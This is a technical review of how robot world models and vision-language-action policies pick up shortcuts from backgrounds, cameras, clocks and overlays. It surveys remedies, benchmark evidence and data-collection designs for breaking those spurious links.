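A theorem guaranteeing that a model recovers every variable can be true even if the model fails on clips from many kitchens. The encoder that outputs only the wall gets a perfect score but recovers nothing about the arm, so any such theorem must assume conditions that exclude this case. Robot developers have reason to doubt that their recordings meet those conditions if the background varies between clips but stays fixed within each one.

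### Predicting the action from two states

One remedy is to train the latent representation to support a task besides predicting later latent representations. In inverse dynamics, an additional network takes the latent representations of two consecutive frames and predicts which action the agent took between them.

If the encoder represents only the wall, the network can't accurately predict the arm's action from the two latent representations. Neither depends on what the arm did, so the network can only guess the average action for that kitchen. Zhang and colleagues show that if the actions have a variance of 1 and the background gives no information about them, the average squared error is at least 1. With a weight of 50, this error adds at least 50 to the training loss.

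The evaluation on the DROID videos compared each planned arm movement with the path the human operator had taken. A score of 100 means the paths were the same, 0 means the plan was as good as not moving, and a negative score means it was worse. One model without inverse dynamics finished at −81, whereas models with it averaged 31. No robot carried out the plans, so the scores measure agreement with the operator, not success at the task.

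Zhang and colleagues also tried rewarding the latent representation for changing over time, which requires no record of the actions. The predictor then no longer just copied its input, but the final planning scores were only 2, −15 and −6 at the three reward strengths they tried. A clock would also satisfy this reward, because it changes continually and predictably.

Inverse dynamics tends to miss things the agent does not control. In Pong, it captured the bats but not the ball or the score. Sobal and colleagues found the same in a test with several dots, where it captured the dot the agent moved but not a stationary one. A household robot trained this way could fail to represent a mug it has not yet touched.

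Inverse dynamics is more likely to preserve a feature when the actions in the training data depend on it. In Pendharkar's experiments, it lost the random patch when the actions were also random, with a probe accuracy of 52 per cent, but accuracy was 100 per cent when the actions usually responded to the patch. Demonstrations by a person who always reacts to the smoke alarm should therefore help to preserve its light.

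Inverse dynamics can stop a world model from filling up with irrelevant backgrounds, but it does not protect against the shortcuts that mislead policies, because a spurious correlation can also help to predict the action. If every shelf demonstration takes place at the tiled wall, the wall becomes predictive of the action, and an encoder that outputs only the wall is penalised less.

### Comparing moments from the same clip

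Contrastive JEPAs allow a different remedy. Their loss usually compares the predicted latent representation with the true next one and with negatives from other clips at the same time step, so the model can pick out the right clip from the wall alone. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (Gulati and Nemenman, 2026) instead takes the negatives from other moments of the same clip. All the candidates then share a wall, so the model can't use it to tell them apart.

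The tests used the moving dot and real videos of a swinging pendulum, both with artificial noise added. Under strong fixed noise, the usual loss gave errors close to those of random guessing. With negatives from the same clip, the errors were close to those of a network trained directly on the correct positions.

The method had most difficulty with noise that changed noticeably within a clip but slowly enough to be predictable. Longer clips reduced this error without removing it. Each clip also has to show enough of the possible motion. If the motion repeats within a clip, some negatives show the same state as the right answer, and training pushes apart latent representations that should be alike.

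This remedy could make matters worse for a clock. Its reading is different at every moment of the clip, so the predictor could advance the reading by one step and pick the candidate that matches. A timer that starts with each clip would not help the predictor under the usual comparison, because every candidate shows the same reading, but it would identify the right answer every time under the new comparison. Gulati and Nemenman used noise that was fixed or drifted at random, so their results do not show whether this happens.

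### Predicting what changed

MotionJEPA starts by subtracting each frame from the next. A fixed wall cancels out, and only what has changed remains. A second encoder compresses this difference image into a short list of numbers d, and another network has to predict d from the latent representations z of the two frames. It can do so only if z contains information about what moved. The full loss is

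L = ‖z_{t+1} − ẑ_{t+1}‖² + 0.25 SIGReg(z) + 2 SIGReg(d) + 0.5 ‖d − d̂‖²

where ẑ and d̂ are the predictions. The SIGReg term for d is necessary because the second encoder could otherwise collapse as well. The method requires no record of the actions, and the extra networks are needed only during training.

Karmann and colleagues tested planning in four simulated tasks after replacing the plain backgrounds with a wood texture. Each run showed a different part of the texture, which stayed fixed throughout the run. The table gives average success rates for two planning distances.

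| Model | 25 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 20.4% | 11.8% |
| LeWorldModel, SIGReg pooled over time | 41.7% | 31.9% |
| Inverse dynamics | 77.2% | 59.3% |
| MotionJEPA | 81.8% | 70.3% |
| MotionJEPA with inverse dynamics | 86.4% | 71.6% |

The second row applies SIGReg to frames from all time steps together, which penalises the model for repeating the same latent representation. Pooling the time steps helped here but did not prevent collapse in the DROID runs.

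The gap between MotionJEPA and inverse dynamics is modest at 25 steps. Inverse dynamics did better at pushing a T-shaped block (83.6 per cent against 78.4), and the two were almost level on a navigation task (100 and 99.6 per cent). The methods also preserve different information. In Pong, MotionJEPA kept both the score and the ball, which the agent does not control.

MotionJEPA therefore makes the latent representation more complete without making it more selective. In the dinosaur game, it also preserved the drifting clouds. A clock's hand would appear in the difference images like anything else that moves, so nothing in the method would make the model leave it out.

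### Grouping states by what they lead to

Deciding whether a signal matters requires some information about the task. Bisimulation, an idea from reinforcement learning, treats two states as equivalent if they lead to the same rewards now and in the future. Two views of the kitchen that differ only in the time on the clock would then have the same latent representation, unless the time affected the reward. The representation would still have to include the smoke alarm's light, because it is relevant to future rewards.

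Pendharkar compared this ideal with what a JEPA learned about the random patch. According to the theory, the bright and dark versions should be 1 apart. He measured the separation between the two groups of latent representations on a different scale and found about 2.0 for the reconstruction model and 0.1 for the JEPA. These figures come from a single training run.

Adding reward information to the JEPA's training solved the problem in Pendharkar's environments. The latent representation then kept the features that affected the reward, whether or not the agent controlled them, and dropped the rest, whereas reconstruction had kept everything. Few labels were needed. With rewards for 2 per cent of the steps, the probe recovered the patch 77 per cent of the time, and with rewards for 5 per cent, it always did. Pendharkar used images of at most 32 by 32 pixels and a cue that carried a single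 bit, so a robot in a real kitchen may need many more labels.

A developer without reward labels can add a training task that depends on a particular part of the scene. In the experiments with two pairs of photographs, Levy and colleagues also trained the encoder to reconstruct a coarse version of one photograph. The latent representation then contained more about that photograph and, when the reconstruction task had the highest weight, almost as much about its partner, which the encoder never had to reconstruct. Requiring a robot's world model to recover the position of the mug might similarly help it keep track of the gripper that moves the mug. But the representation also contained less about the unrelated pair of photographs, so a developer would have to check everything the robot needs, not only what the new task targets.

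## How strong is the evidence from homes and real robots?

Games and simulators let researchers replace a wall or speed up a clock while keeping everything else the same. Homes are harder to control, and studies of household robots often report little more than success rates. The conclusions researchers can draw from a success rate depend on what changed between training and test.

The strongest evidence comes from changing only the suspected signal, preferably to another value that appeared in training, as in the swapped test with the two kitchen walls. A drop in performance when the surroundings change is weaker evidence, because unfamiliar images also make it harder to recognise objects and judge distances. A plausible inference is weaker still, for instance that the robot could have learned to use a signal because that signal accompanied the task in the training data.

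Two studies give direct evidence of shortcut learning on real robot arms. π0 made mistakes after Xing and colleagues swapped two familiar camera positions, and a blue towel that Gerigk and colleagues put in the background affected their robot's behavior. Zhang and An give direct evidence from simulation, where pauses made their arm stop counting too soon. The idea that a household robot might tell the time from daylight is an inference.

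A drop in success under disturbance does not by itself prove that a policy relies on a shortcut. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLA models on 40 simulated tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths. π0.5 succeeded in 97.0 per cent of undisturbed runs, but motion blur cut its success to about a third of that level, and the strongest blur left it with almost none. Blur gives no hint about the task, so no correlation between the two could have misled the policy. It probably failed because the images were too unclear.

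### Finding the way in unfamiliar houses

Simulated navigation provided some of the early evidence that agents do worse in unfamiliar homes. In the Room-to-Room benchmark, an agent follows written directions through scans of real buildings, moving between fixed viewpoints. *Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Zhang, Tan and Bansal, 2020) compared the results of ten earlier agents. Nine did between 9.7 and 30.9 percentage points better in houses they had seen during training, and the tenth did equally badly in familiar and unfamiliar houses. The paper's own baseline agent succeeded 56.1 per cent of the time in familiar houses and 47.5 per cent in unfamiliar ones.

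The researchers tested two other possible explanations for the gap between familiar and unfamiliar houses. The directions for unfamiliar houses might have used less familiar wording, but the gap remained when they compared directions that were equally close to the training examples. The agent might also have memorised which viewpoints connect to which. But an agent trained with its visual input replaced by zeros succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time in familiar houses and 41.0 per cent in unfamiliar ones, so the layout could not explain the gap. In unfamiliar houses, an agent that could see did only 6.5 points better than one that could not.

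Familiarity with a house helped the agent mainly near its training routes. Zhang and colleagues trained an agent on some floors of the houses, and it succeeded on 62.5 per cent of routes that crossed its training routes, 47.8 per cent of routes on other floors of the same houses and 42.4 per cent of routes in different houses.

In the most informative experiment, Zhang and colleagues retrained the agent on different visual inputs. The baseline agent received each view as 2,048 numbers from an image classifier, which reflect colours and textures as well as objects. The retrained versions instead received either the classifier's probabilities for 1,000 categories or 42 numbers estimating how much of the view each type of object or surface filled.

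| Visual input | Familiar houses | Unfamiliar houses |
|---|---|---|
| Original features | 56.1% | 47.5% |
| Category probabilities | 47.1% | 48.2% |
| Estimated areas | 52.6% | 53.3% |

With category probabilities, the gap closed almost entirely because the agent got worse in familiar houses. Much of its earlier advantage there must have come from visual details that didn't help elsewhere. The estimated areas also improved its performance in unfamiliar houses.

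This result is better evidence than a drop in performance alone, because the houses, directions and training method stayed the same. It still does not show that the agent relied on a shortcut, because the new inputs removed all fine visual detail at once. The original agent may have recognised a particular sofa and remembered where to turn, or it may have had trouble recognising unfamiliar sofas.

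In *Scaling Data Generation in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) later reduced the gap on this benchmark to less than one point with training data from more than 1,200 additional environments. Their agent succeeded on 80 per cent of the test routes, compared with 86 per cent for people.

### Answering questions without looking

In embodied question answering, an agent starts somewhere in a simulated house and receives a question such as "What color is the car?" It is supposed to find the car and look. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (2018) compared such agents with programs that received only the question. One program gave the most common answer to that question in the training data, or to the most similar question if there was no exact match.

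| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer overall | 17.15% |
| Most common answer to the same question | 48.45% |
| Best agent with a camera, starting 10 steps away | 53.58% |
| Best agent with a camera, starting 50 steps away | 44.32% |

The blind program did well because only 6 of the 933 test questions were new and many questions had one especially common answer. This proves that a shortcut was available, but we can only infer that the agents with cameras used it. The result from the *Sonic* agent that saw only the scoreboard has the same limitation.

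*Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019) measured navigation as well as answers. The blind approach had the best answer accuracy of the methods compared but was no better than chance at navigation, so a developer who scored only the answers would have ranked it first.

Some later benchmarks allow for this problem. *CityEQA* (2025), which moved the task outdoors, included baselines in which language models received no images. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026) tested question answering and action separately. On its offline questions, people scored 85.9 and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 57.7. In its interactive tasks, several smaller models answered a moderate share of the questions but almost never completed the task. This resembles the 2018 result, but these models may have understood the scene and been unable to act on it.

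### Changing one thing at a time

Tests of robot manipulation have had a similar problem. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test scenes in the standard version of LIBERO differ from the training scenes only by tiny shifts in the objects' positions. A policy can therefore score above 90 per cent by repeating memorised movements.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in *LIBERO-Plus*, changing seven factors one at a time. They varied the background by changing the textures of walls and work surfaces, choosing from 950 textures. They moved the camera up to twice as far away, shifted it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees. The table gives success rates for some of the models.

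| Model | Original | Camera | Background | Lighting | Arm's starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 25.3% | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 92.4% | 85.8% | 37.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 92.5% | 68.2% | 43.7% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 78.5% | 79.6% | 6.6% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 24.8% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 80.0% | 59.1% | 50.3% |
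| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 0.3% | 14.5% | 29.4% | 30.2% |

In most of these models, moving the camera reduced performance far more than changing the background did. This drop can be explained without any spurious correlation, because the policy's conversion from image positions to arm movements is wrong once the camera has moved. A wrist camera helps because it travels with the arm, so its view of the gripper stays the same.

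A small drop in success does not rule out a shortcut either. OpenVLA-OFT was almost unaffected by new backgrounds, but its success on LIBERO's Object tasks also hardly changed when Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction. Like the image-only model that Lian and colleagues trained, it must have identified the task from the scene. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that VLA models revert to a training task when they see objects from it, even when the instruction asks for something different.

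Fei and colleagues also provided direct evidence by changing only the goal. In a scene where the policies had learned to pick up the alphabet soup, the researchers asked for the tomato sauce, which was also there. Success fell almost to zero, and the policies still tended to go for the soup. Poor visual recognition would not explain such consistent mistakes.

In tests by Chen and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT kept about two thirds of its success when the instruction was reworded, vague or misspelt, but almost none when it contained distracting text. A policy that never used the instruction would have been unaffected by these changes, so we can't conclude that these models ignore language altogether. The two groups may have tested differently trained versions of the model, so their results need not conflict.

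### An object that never moves

Objects that always stand in the same place can also be predictable signals. Zhou and colleagues replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup but still asked for the dressing, and the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the robot reached for the usual spot and closed its gripper on air. A meaningless instruction such as "xxx" produced nearly the same movement as the real instruction.

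When the object was moved by increasing distances, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once it was more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual position, while π0.5 had some success up to about 0.4. The arm often moved towards the old position, as it would if the model had memorised it. Because only the object's position changed, these errors are direct evidence of memorisation. However, some of the evidence consists of individual examples, so we can be more confident that the behaviour occurs than about how often it does.

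Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Is OpenVLA Truly Robust?*, found that OpenVLA succeeded only when the target stood in one of the two positions used in training, and even then no more than half the time. It reached for one of the two positions at random, without using the image to locate the object.

The success rates alone make it plausible that the policy was choosing at random between two memorised positions. Such a policy would succeed about 50 per cent of the time at each position and never anywhere else. A policy that could find the object would do well at both, and one that had memorised a single position would do well there and fail at the other. The study tested only one model, an early VLA, so its result may not apply to newer ones.

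### Do newer models still have these weaknesses?

Scores on LIBERO-Plus have improved much since 2025, when the best model that Fei and colleagues had not trained on varied scenes scored 69.6 per cent overall. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent for its own model and 85.7 per cent for π0.5. Its model scored 94.1 per cent when backgrounds changed, but still had trouble with changes of viewpoint. Part of the improvement may come from different training data. Fei and colleagues had already raised OpenVLA-OFT's score with a moved camera from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent by training it on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations.

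The same generation of models did less well in other tests. Across all the disturbances in LIBERO-MOR, π0.5 succeeded 62.7 per cent of the time and Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 57.4 per cent of the time. Covering part of the image did the most harm on average. In *X2Real* (2026), a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks, one recent policy's score fell from 53.9 to 34.3 per cent in out-of-distribution tests.

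*LocoManiLab* (2026), a testbed for humanoid robots that walk and handle objects, reported a sharper contrast. The XR-1 policy averaged 80.2 per cent on tasks from its training, but no policy averaged more than 15.5 per cent in unfamiliar scenes. A new scene changes the walls, lighting, viewpoints and distances all at once, so even a drop this large does not show what the policies had relied on.

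Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, propose a way to get closer to the cause. Like Greydanus and colleagues, they blur parts of the image and measure how much the policy's output changes, but they blur many random combinations of regions and average the results to score each region's influence. They then calculate what share of the most influential regions lies in parts of the image that should not matter, such as a wall. If 10 of the 40 most influential regions are on the wall, the share is 0.25. In their experiments, this share predicted how well policies performed in new conditions.

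The measurement is an intervention, but Atrey and colleagues' objection to blurred images also applies to it. A high ratio doesn't necessarily indicate a shortcut, since a policy may be using the wall to locate the camera.

### Real arms with a new tablecloth and a moved camera

*Learning to Move Before Learning to Do* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three policies on a real WidowX arm with two tasks, putting a carrot on a plate and pushing a pumpkin to the left. The first policy learned only from 200 demonstrations per task. The second had first trained on inverse dynamics, using 30 hours of the arm's own random movements. The third, NORA, had trained beforehand on about a million demonstrations from other robots. The table gives success rates for the pumpkin task.

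| Condition | Demonstrations only | Random movement first | NORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set-up | 55% | 75% | 85% |
| Unfamiliar objects nearby | 5% | 65% | 60% |
| Coloured cloth on the table | 0% | 65% | 55% |
| Camera moved | 0% | 25% | 0% |

In the carrot task with the camera moved, the policy that had practised random movement succeeded in 15 per cent of trials and the others in none. There were a little over 600 trials, so each success rate is based on about 20. The advantage over NORA in the pumpkin task with the cloth is therefore only two successes, which could be chance. With the camera moved, the policy that had practised random movement succeeded about 8 times across both tasks, and the other two never did.

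Shi and colleagues blame spurious correlations in the background for some of these failures. The experiment can't confirm that, because they did not pair a particular cloth or camera position with each task in training and then swap the pairs. After the camera moved, the two policies that failed completely often grasped at empty space, as one would expect if they were still converting images to movements as they had for the old camera position. The results are good evidence that real robots are fragile, but they don't establish why performance dropped.

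Recent policies can cope with moderate changes on real hardware. *WLA³* (2026) tested an AgiBot G1 robot on six tasks with new object positions, lighting and backgrounds. Its model averaged 81.9 per cent, compared with 66.2 per cent for π0.5. The averages combine all three changes, so they do not measure the effect of the background alone.

### Ten homes in and around New York

Shafiullah, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *On Bringing Robots Home*, tested a robot system called Dobb·E in ten homes on 109 tasks, such as opening doors, pulling out chairs and picking up towels. For each task, a person first recorded about five minutes of demonstrations in the same home, using a hand-held grabber with an iPhone attached. A mobile robot with an identical phone on its wrist then attempted the task ten times. It succeeded 81 per cent of the time overall, and at least half the time on 102 of the tasks.

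Dobb·E's success is no evidence that household robots are immune to shortcuts based on the room or the time of day. The system's image encoder had trained on recordings from 22 other homes, but each policy learned its task in the home where the robot then performed it, so these figures do not compare familiar homes with unfamiliar ones. The robot also had a separate policy for each task, so it could not have used the room or the time of day to identify which task to do.

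In one home, the robot failed to open an air fryer when its arm cast a strong shadow that had been absent from the demonstrations. The failures stopped after the researchers switched on an overhead light. Elsewhere, the robot pulled out a table despite strong shadows, and in another home it straightened a cushion at night after learning from daytime demonstrations. The phone's camera had brightened the night images enough that they looked much like the daytime ones.

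Switching on the light was a real intervention, and it showed that the lighting caused the failures. But the shadow was an unfamiliar disturbance rather than a shortcut, because the policy had never seen it and so could not have learned to rely on it.

Reflections are a more plausible source of a shortcut. In front of a mirror or shiny surface, the demonstrations showed the reflection of the person holding the grabber, but the robot later saw its own reflection. The person's reflection moved with the grabber, so a policy could have used it to predict the next movement, as the driving policy used the brake light. In the clearest example, which involved another air fryer, the robot failed all ten attempts. But the shiny handle also disrupted the phone's depth sensor, so it is only an inference that the policy relied on the reflection.

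Depth readings alone caused failures when the robot had to open window blinds. It was dark beyond the glass, and the readings were very noisy. A policy that used depth succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, while one trained without it succeeded in all 10. Depth helped in most other tasks, so Shafiullah and colleagues could not simply have left it out.

One failure had the opposite cause, a lack of distinctive surroundings. The robot had to move an object from one shelf to another, but the two shelves looked the same in its camera images. Its policy used only the latest observation, so the robot could not tell whether it had just picked the object up or was about to put it down, and it failed all ten attempts. A policy trained to put the object on a red book on the other shelf succeeded 7 times out of 10. The book was a useful landmark, but a policy that relied on it might well fail if someone removed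 it.

### Where household evidence is thin

Sorted by signal, the strongest evidence from these studies of physical robots is as follows.

| Signal | Arm in a laboratory | Robot in a home |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | Direct | Inference |
| Background | Direct | Inference |
| Lighting and shadows | No clear effect in one small test | Direct for failure, not for a shortcut |
| Elapsed time | Inference from simulation | Inference from simulation |
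| Wall clock, timestamp or other overlay | Inference | Inference |

Tests of robots trained in many homes can show how much variety helps, but not which signal a robot relied on. Finding that out would require recording one task in each of two rooms of the same home, then testing each task in the other room. Xing and colleagues did a similar swap with two cameras on a laboratory bench, but none of the household studies did.

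The evidence is weakest for clocks and camera overlays. No study reviewed here tested whether a household robot acts differently when a visible clock shows a different time or a camera overlay shows a different date. A developer could run a first test for overlays without a robot, by changing the date in recorded images to another date from the training data and checking whether the policy's predicted actions change.

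## How should robot data be collected and selected to break these links?

Changing the date in recorded images can reveal that a policy relies on an overlay, but the next policy will learn the same shortcut unless the training data change. In the notation used for the two kitchen walls, the aim is to make the nuisance factors v independent of the factors u that determine the right action:

p(u, v) = p(u) p(v)

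Two walls are enough to break the link between wall and task if both tasks take place equally often at each. More walls help by preparing the policy for walls it has never seen. Variety alone does not break such links, and it made the problem worse when Xing and colleagues gave each task its own camera position.

### A plan for one household

Suppose the kitchen robot has to put a mug, a bowl or a glass on a tray, depending on the instruction. All three objects are on the table in every recording, and the owner shuffles them between demonstrations. The robot should work in three rooms, with three camera positions and at three times of day. That makes 27 set-ups, or 81 combinations of set-up and object.

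The owner can manage with these nine set-ups, where each cell gives the camera position:

| | Morning | Afternoon | Evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Left | Centre | Right |
| Dining room | Centre | Right | Left |
| Study | Right | Left | Centre |

Each room occurs once with each camera position and once at each time of day, and each camera position occurs once at each time of day. The next table compares four plans, and its last two columns show how often a policy could pick the right object without using the instruction.

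| Plan | Set-ups | Combinations | From one nuisance factor | From all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate set-up for each object | 3 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Nine set-ups, one object in each | 9 | 9 | 33% | 100% |
| Nine set-ups, all objects in each | 9 | 27 | 33% | 33% |
| Every combination | 27 | 81 | 33% | 33% |

In the plan with one object in each of nine set-ups, the room and the viewpoint together identify the object, and a camera image shows both. The owner would miss this by checking one factor at a time, because with a suitable choice of objects each factor looks balanced on its own. Recording all three objects in each set-up removes the link completely, with a third of the combinations. The owner could finish one room a day.

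This plan leaves out 18 set-ups, such as the kitchen in the morning with the camera on the right. The robot will have to handle these as new combinations of familiar conditions. The share of set-ups that can be left out grows quickly with more factors. Four nuisance factors with four values each allow 256 set-ups, but 16 are enough to include every pair of values.

The order of recording matters too. If the owner records ten mugs, then ten bowls, then ten glasses, a clock or the fading daylight will again reveal the object. Drawing the next instruction at random just before each demonstration prevents this. It also protects against signals nobody thought of, because anything settled before the draw can match the instruction only by chance. It does not help with signals that arise during the task, such as a gripper light or the time since the demonstration began. In Zhang and An's experiments,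 adding artificial pauses did not reliably fix the problem with elapsed time.

### Do policies cope with the missing combinations?

Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested similar reductions in data collection in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*. With N factors of k values each, covering every combination takes on the order of kᴺ changes to the scene, while showing every value at least once takes about kN. They had a real robot arm put a fork into a container, and varied the fork, its position, the container, the table's height and the table's texture. Four values of each of these five factors make 1,024 combinations, of which they recorded 16, with ten demonstrations of each.

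The study compared two ways of choosing the 16. In the "L" plan, the experimenter changes one factor and returns to the starting arrangement before changing another. In the "Stair" plan, the experimenter keeps earlier changes in place while changing the next factor, so the values mix more. In two unfamiliar kitchens, the policy trained on Stair data succeeded in 31 of 40 trials, the one trained on L data in 24, and one trained without any variation in 1. All three had also trained on the Bridge recordings. Without Bridge, the Stair policy never succeeded and the L policy succeeded 11 times.

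A simulated experiment included a "Diagonal" plan, which changes all the factors at once and never reuses a value. It covers as many values as the other plans, but each value always appears with the same values of the other factors. Diagonal did nearly as well as the other plans when two factors varied. When five varied, only the Stair plan clearly beat random combinations.

These results support mixing the factors, but they concern how well a policy handles new combinations. The real robot had only one task, so its policy could not have learned to infer the task from the kitchen. In the original kitchen, the policy handled 8 of 9 new combinations of fork type and table texture, but only 2 of 9 new combinations of fork position and table height. Fork position and table height both change how the arm has to move, which suggests that training data needs to cover more combinations of such factors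 than of factors like fork type and table texture.

### A camera on a second arm

Changing the camera position by hand is tedious, so *The Moving Eye* uses a second robot arm to do it. One arm puts pens into a holder while the other carries the camera. In some recordings, the camera stays still for five episodes and then moves to a new position. In others, it moves continuously at 5 centimetres per second. The table shows how GR00T N1, a VLA model, performed in tests with a moving camera.

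| Training data | Success |
|---|---|
| Moving camera only | 54.8% |
| Half moving, half varied still positions | 83.3% |
| A quarter moving, three quarters varied still positions | 89.0% |
| Varied still positions only | 80.5% |

*The Moving Eye* argues that adding still viewpoints is not enough. But in this test, still viewpoints alone came within 8.5 points of the best mixture, and the best proportion differed between models. Adding footage from a moving camera helped, while using it in place of still footage worked poorly.

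Moving the pen holder gave evidence of a remaining shortcut. A policy trained with many still camera positions and a fixed holder succeeded 95.0 per cent of the time, but only 71.9 per cent after the holder moved by its own width. A policy trained on the mixture succeeded 91.9 per cent of the time before the move and 90.6 per cent after it. However, the mixture also contained recordings with the holder in different places, so the smaller drop can't be attributed to the camera's movement. The simplest reading is that breaking a link with the holder's position takes varying the holder, not just the camera.

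Camera variety carried over from one task to another. A policy trained on five objects other than pens, from a single viewpoint, succeeded in 43 per cent of trials with a moving camera. When pen recordings with varied viewpoints made up half the training data, success rose to 83 per cent. Pairing varied viewpoints with pens could have created a new shortcut, but the high success rate suggests that it did little harm here.

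### How many rooms are enough?

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) measured the value of additional rooms in more than 15,000 trials on real robots. People recorded demonstrations with a hand-held gripper in up to 32 environments, and the researchers tested each policy in eight new ones. The shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law:

1 − score = β Xᵅ

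X is the number of training environments, objects, or pairs of the two, and α is negative, so each doubling of X removes the same fraction of the remaining shortfall. When trained in 32 environments, with a different object in each and 50 demonstrations per pair, policies for four tasks succeeded about 90 per cent of the time in new places with new objects. Adding demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping. Further gains in new environments require many more pairs. For placing a computer mouse on its pad, the policy scored 0.93 with 32 pairs, and the fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191.

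The study recommends one object per environment, because using more objects in each made no difference once there were 16 environments. Following this advice pairs each object with one room. That is harmless for a policy that only pours water, but if a developer pooled such recordings to train a robot that takes instructions, the robot could identify the object from the room alone.

A larger experiment, reported in *π0.5* (2025), varied the number of homes. Physical Intelligence trained versions of its π0.5 model on household recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version saw the same number of distinct samples, so more homes did not mean more data. Performance on four chores in unfamiliar mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a control model that had trained in the test homes.

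That result depended on the rest of the training data, which included data from other robots, laboratory tasks and images from the web. Without these, even a model trained on data from the test homes did much worse. The number of homes is therefore only a partial measure of how much variety a policy needs.

The company also measured how often the robot picked up the object named in the instruction, which is closer to a test for shortcuts. This rate rose steadily with the number of locations. But new homes also brought new objects, and nobody changed which tasks were paired with which rooms, so the rate could have risen because the robot got better at recognizing objects. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a successor that recombines skills from different tasks, for instance to use unfamiliar kitchen appliances.

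Training in a variety of scenes does not replace training on a variety of objects. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), training on a single object in up to 16 scenes raised success in new scenes by 31 to 36.5 percentage points, depending on which of two methods was used. With unfamiliar objects, both methods at first did worse than the policy they started from, and only one recovered as the number of scenes grew.

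### Can there be too much diversity?

In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) challenge the idea that every kind of variety helps. They drew three equal-sized samples from AgiBot World, a collection of more than a million recordings from one type of robot, and used each to prepare a policy for four new tasks.

| Sample | Average score (maximum 1) |
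|---|---|
| All recordings from a tenth of the scenes | 0.33 |
| The tenth of tasks most relevant to the test | 0.36 |
| A tenth of the recordings of every task | 0.46 |

The most varied sample performed best even though it contained fewer recordings of the tested skills. Losing scenes also did more harm than losing skills when the test conditions were unfamiliar. Shi and colleagues therefore agree with the scaling studies on rooms and scenes.

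The studies disagree about the value of varying robots and people. Given enough new demonstrations, a model pretrained on AgiBot World adapted to other robots at least as well as one pretrained on Open X-Embodiment. On a real two-armed robot, the AgiBot World model had an average score of 0.43, compared with 0.38 for the other. This is consistent with the view that variety helps little when each laboratory contributes its own tasks in its own rooms, but it doesn't confirm it, because the two datasets also differ in quality.

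Variation between demonstrators can do harm because two people may move an arm along the same path at different speeds, which pairs the same image with different correct movements for the next fraction of a second. Shi and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the typical speed for each image and rescaled the recorded movements to match. The average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, the same gain they got from using 2.5 times as much data.

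This remedy also steadies the pace of the demonstrations, which could strengthen the link between elapsed time and progress. Shi and colleagues tested new objects, scenes and distractions, but not pauses, so this risk is an inference.

### Filtering out overlays

Developers who train on other people's videos can't plan the recording, but they can choose what to keep. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes how OpenAI prepared online videos of people playing Minecraft. Keyword searches, some of which included "no webcam", yielded about 270,000 hours. For about 320 dollars, workers labelled 8,800 frames as clean, unsuitable, or containing additions such as channel logos, subscribe buttons or a picture of the narrator. A classifier trained on these labels checked three frames per second. OpenAI kept videos with at least 80 per cent clean frames and extracted the clean stretches of five seconds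 or more.

The filter left the game's own health bar and item bar in the picture. These are overlays too, but a player needs them to decide when to eat or which tool to use, so they belong in u. Filtering out all on-screen graphics would remove this useful information along with the logos.

Other pipelines filter their data differently. *D2E* (2025) keeps inventory menus and map screens because its model is meant to handle any desktop program. Magne and colleagues, who masked the on-screen controller, also discarded stretches in which the player did little, keeping 55 per cent of the footage. This is safe for their model, which sees one frame at a time, but removing pauses could strengthen the link between elapsed time and progress in a model with memory.

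*Game2World Engine* (2026) measured the harm directly by training otherwise identical video-generation models on the same 5,442 game clips with and without interface graphics. Removing the graphics improved the overall quality score by 6.83 per cent and the motion score by 18.8 per cent. These scores do not measure whether a policy would choose better actions. *GameScrub* (2026) gives a reason to expect problems in controllable models, which could learn to reproduce overlays that react to the player's input.

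All these examples come from games. A robot's owner has the easier option of switching off the printed timestamp and saving the time in a separate file.

### Changing the weight of whole datasets

Reweighting keeps all the recordings but changes how often training uses them. Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Mix*, start by training a reference policy on the ordinary mixture. They then train a second policy while adjusting a weight αᵢ for each sub-dataset Dᵢ:

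min over π, max over α, of Σ αᵢ [L(π, Dᵢ) − L(π_ref, Dᵢ)]

L is the prediction error, and the difference in brackets is how much larger the new policy's error is than the reference policy's. The weights therefore shift towards sub-datasets where the new policy can improve, and away from those that are trivial or too noisy for either policy to predict. The developer then trains the final policy with the average weights.

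On 11 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, Re-Mix outperformed weighting by size by 38 per cent and weights chosen by experts by 32 per cent. Selecting a quarter of the data with Re-Mix's weights gave a success rate of 82.5 per cent on four real tasks, compared with 52.5 per cent for the experts' weights and 37.5 per cent for selection by size. Re-Mix brought no notable gain on the full Bridge dataset. *ProMix* (2026) reports a statistically comparable success rate with a search that needs less computation.

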